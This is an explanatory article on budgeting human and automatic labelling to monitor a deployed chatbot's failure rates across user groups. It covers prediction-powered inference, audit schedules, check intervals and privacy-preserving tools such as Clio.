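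The model grades $N$ conversations that have no human labels, and $\tilde f_j$ is its grade for conversation $j$. It also grades $n$ other conversations that people have labelled, where $f_i$ is the model's grade and $Y_i$ is the human one. Each grade is 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable answer. Suppose the model marks 14% of 10,000 unlabelled conversations as failures. In the labelled sample, it marks 13% as failures, while people mark 10%. The model's failure rate is 3 points too high in that sample, so the corrected estimate of the failure rate is 14 − 3 = 11%.

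A later version of the method multiplies the automatic grades by a number $\lambda$, which the evaluator estimates from the data. If the automatic grades are useless, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the result depends almost entirely on the human labels. With plenty of automatic grades, the method saves a share of about $\rho^2$ of the human labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and automatic grades.

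That saving can be smaller than the automatic grader's accuracy suggests. Suppose 10% of answers are failures. A grader that passed every answer would be right 90% of the time but save nothing. A grader that caught 80% of the failures and wrongly failed 5% of the acceptable answers would be right 93.5% of the time, but the saving would be only 46%.

In the example, this grader would cut the human labels needed by about half. Whether it saves money depends on the price of automatic grading. GPT-5.2 labelled TikTok comments for a tenth of a cent each, but in *DRBench Pro* (2026) another model graded long research reports for 27 cents each.

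| Method | Human labels per group per quarter | Automatic grades per group per quarter | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 680 | 0 | \$109,000 |
| Combined, automatic grades at \$0.001 | 353 | 10,353 | \$57,000 |
| Combined, automatic grades at \$0.27 | 353 | 10,353 | \$147,000 |
| Combined, automatic grades at \$0.27 | 415 | 1,915 | \$83,000 |

At 27 cents, the company saves money only if it limits how much the model grades. Even for short texts, the strongest models can cost about two-thirds as much as people. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a cost of £0.41 (about \$0.55) for three people to label an example and estimates about \$0.36 for an expensive commercial model. A self-hosted model would have cost at most a quarter of a cent.

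The company has to estimate the correction separately for each group. If the grader is 3 points too strict in English and 4 points too lenient in Hindi, applying the English correction to Hindi would make the Hindi error rate look 7 points lower than it is.

The correction also needs new human labels after each update, because the grader may judge the new model's style differently. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which a new version is 2 points better but appears 0.25 points worse, because the automatic grader is 3 points less likely to recognise a good answer from it. Grading more answers automatically would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

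An update is cheaper to check if both versions answer the same prompts, because some prompts are hard for both and those shared failures cancel out in the comparison. If the two versions' failures have a correlation of 0.5, the company needs about 350 prompts per group instead of 680. If it already has labels for the old version, testing an update across all eight groups would cost about \$14,000 without automatic grading.

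Prediction-powered inference can reduce this cost too. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested it on six machine-translation datasets by comparing systems that had translated the same texts. In such comparisons, the saving depends on how well the automatic grader predicts the difference between two systems' human scores. A grader that can tell hard texts from easy ones may still predict that difference poorly.

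### Triggered checks and random audits

The company could also spend less by checking a group only when something suggests a problem, such as a rise in complaints or in the failures found by automatic grading. If two groups a quarter trigger a check, the human labels cost \$27,200 a year instead of \$108,800. But the company would never check a group whose failures produce no such signal.

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, studied a similar problem with software changes by simulating a company. Changes that do very well on an offline test go straight to users, while less certain ones first go through an A/B test, which gives the change to a random subset of users. At some point in the simulation, the largest gains on the offline test stop translating into benefits for users. After that, without audits, 31% of the changes that skipped the A/B test failed to help users or harmed them, although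 the promised maximum was 10%.

Monitoring the company's existing A/B tests detected this problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs. When the company also tested a random 40% of the changes that would otherwise have skipped testing, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three or four rounds. The 40% audit rate is high, and the simulation did not include user groups. But the reason for random audits also applies to user groups, because a team that collects labels only after an alarm cannot find out which problems its alarms miss.

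In the chatbot example, the company could audit the two groups with signals and one of the other six, chosen at random. That raises the cost to \$40,800 a year. With random selection, a group that never triggers an alarm has a 48% chance of going a year without an audit. Auditing the six groups in turn would reach each of them within 18 months, which seems better unless someone who knew the schedule could exploit it.

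### How often to check

Frequent checks shorten the time a failure can continue unnoticed. The smallest group has 20,000 conversations a month, so a rise in its failure rate from 10% to 15% causes 1,000 extra failures a month. If the rise begins at a random time and the next check detects it, it goes unnoticed for half the time between checks on average.

| Interval | Cost of labels per year | False results per year | Extra failures before the next check |
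|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | \$27,200 | 0.4 | 6,000 |
| Quarterly | \$108,800 | 1.6 | 1,500 |
| Monthly | \$326,400 | 4.8 | 500 |

If one such rise happens each year, moving from yearly to quarterly checks costs about \$18 per failure prevented. Moving from quarterly to monthly costs about \$218 per additional failure prevented and gives staff three times as many false results to investigate.

A company willing to put a price on a failure can calculate the interval. If a round costs $c$, harmful rises occur $r$ times a year and each causes harm worth $h$ a year until someone finds it, the yearly cost of checks every $T$ years is

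$$\frac{c}{T}+\frac{r\,h\,T}{2},\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad T=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{r\,h}}.$$

In the example, $c$ is \$27,200. If each extra failure causes \$50 of harm, 12,000 a year cause \$600,000 of harm, and the best interval is about 3.6 months. At \$500 per failure, it is about five weeks. Both intervals depend on an estimate of how often error rates rise, and few companies have enough history to estimate that well.

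Quarterly checks can also miss a slow decline in accuracy. If a group's error rate rises by one percentage point each quarter, comparing 680 cases from one quarter with 680 from the quarter before has only about a 9% chance of detecting the first rise. By the fourth quarter the total rise is four points, and a comparison with launch has about a 62% chance of detecting it. The company should therefore keep comparing each quarter with launch as well as with the previous quarter.

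A company can check its model on a schedule, in response to events such as a new update, or both. Rao and colleagues leave this choice open. Testing each update on the same prompts before release is cheap, and scheduled checks on recent conversations can find problems that arise between updates.

### Learning who belongs to each group

To sample by group, the company has to know each user's group before it pays for a label. For traits such as sex or ethnicity, it has to ask users or guess.

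Labels are less informative when software has to guess which group each user belongs to. Suppose one in five people it assigns to a group belongs elsewhere, where the error rate stays at 10%. If the error rate for the group's real members rises from 10% to 15%, the measured rate rises only from 10% to 14%, and detecting the change takes about 1,030 labels instead of 680.

Protecting privacy can limit what a company learns about small groups, as in Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers set questions about each, such as its topic. Software groups similar answers into clusters and discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. Claude then describes each remaining cluster, and another check removes descriptions that contain private information. Analysts see the descriptions and counts but never the conversations.

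Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost \$48.81, about a hundredth of what the example company pays for 1,000 human labels. But Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off" and warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour. It also does not support analysis by geography, so it could not show whether users in one country were getting outdated helpline numbers.

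Suppose 2% of conversations are in a particular language, 0.2% of those contain a particular failure, and the system discards clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. A sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about ten such failures, so the system would discard them before an analyst could see them. The company would need a sample of about 1.25 million to reach 50. Processing that many would cost only about \$600, so the number of available conversations is a bigger obstacle than the price.

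The minimum number of users per cluster is likely to become a bigger obstacle. In 2026, Anthropic used the same tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to give three outside research teams results from about 250,000 conversations each. It also asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results. They identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially as a result. The company in the example would need 5 million conversations if its minimum rose from 50 to 200.

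Outside researchers doubt that even the existing protections are enough. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private medical details from a local copy of Clio that they had filled with chats from invented patients. They argue that the Imperial College audit does not rule out such an attack on the real system. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort.

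Privacy also makes errors harder to find. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that nobody can read the conversations to check. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will report problems even where there are none. Counts from such a tool are therefore a poor substitute for a group's error rate. To correct the counts, people would have to label some real conversations, ideally from users who had agreed to this, though those users may differ from the rest.

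When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate violations of its rules, it drops the minimum group sizes and lets a small number of authorised staff link results to individual accounts. A company could give a few evaluators similar access to study failures in small groups, but its users would have less privacy.

### Repeated tests or a better launch test

The \$109,000 that pays for four rounds with eight groups could instead pay for one launch test with 32 groups. The launch test is better if the company does not yet know which groups its model serves badly. Once it has reasonable results for the main groups, later rounds are more useful.

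Repeated tests become less informative when developers use them to choose between versions. Suppose a company tries 20 versions on the same 680 cases, and all have a true error rate of 10%. If their failures are unrelated, the best one will fail in only about 8% of those cases by chance. Related versions tend to fail on the same cases, which reduces the effect. Developers can also make a version better at the test without making it better for users, as in Schultzberg's simulation. The company can limit both problems by judging the chosen version on new cases that its developers have not seen.

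One round of testing may be enough for a model that nobody updates, if the right answers are stable and the launch test covered every user group and the ways its members use the model. For example, a tool that reads printed numbers on one standard form might need only one round, even if its user groups grow or shrink. One round may also be enough for a tool the company will withdraw within a few months, if its mistakes are easy to correct.

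One round of testing is not enough if a chatbot's developer updates it every few weeks, if the guidelines behind a model's medical advice change, or if people start using a product for something the launch test left out. A company can also be wrong about what is stable. The surgical models at the veterans' hospitals became less accurate even though nobody changed them. A company that plans to test only once should therefore budget for at least one later check, which would cost \$27,200 in this example.
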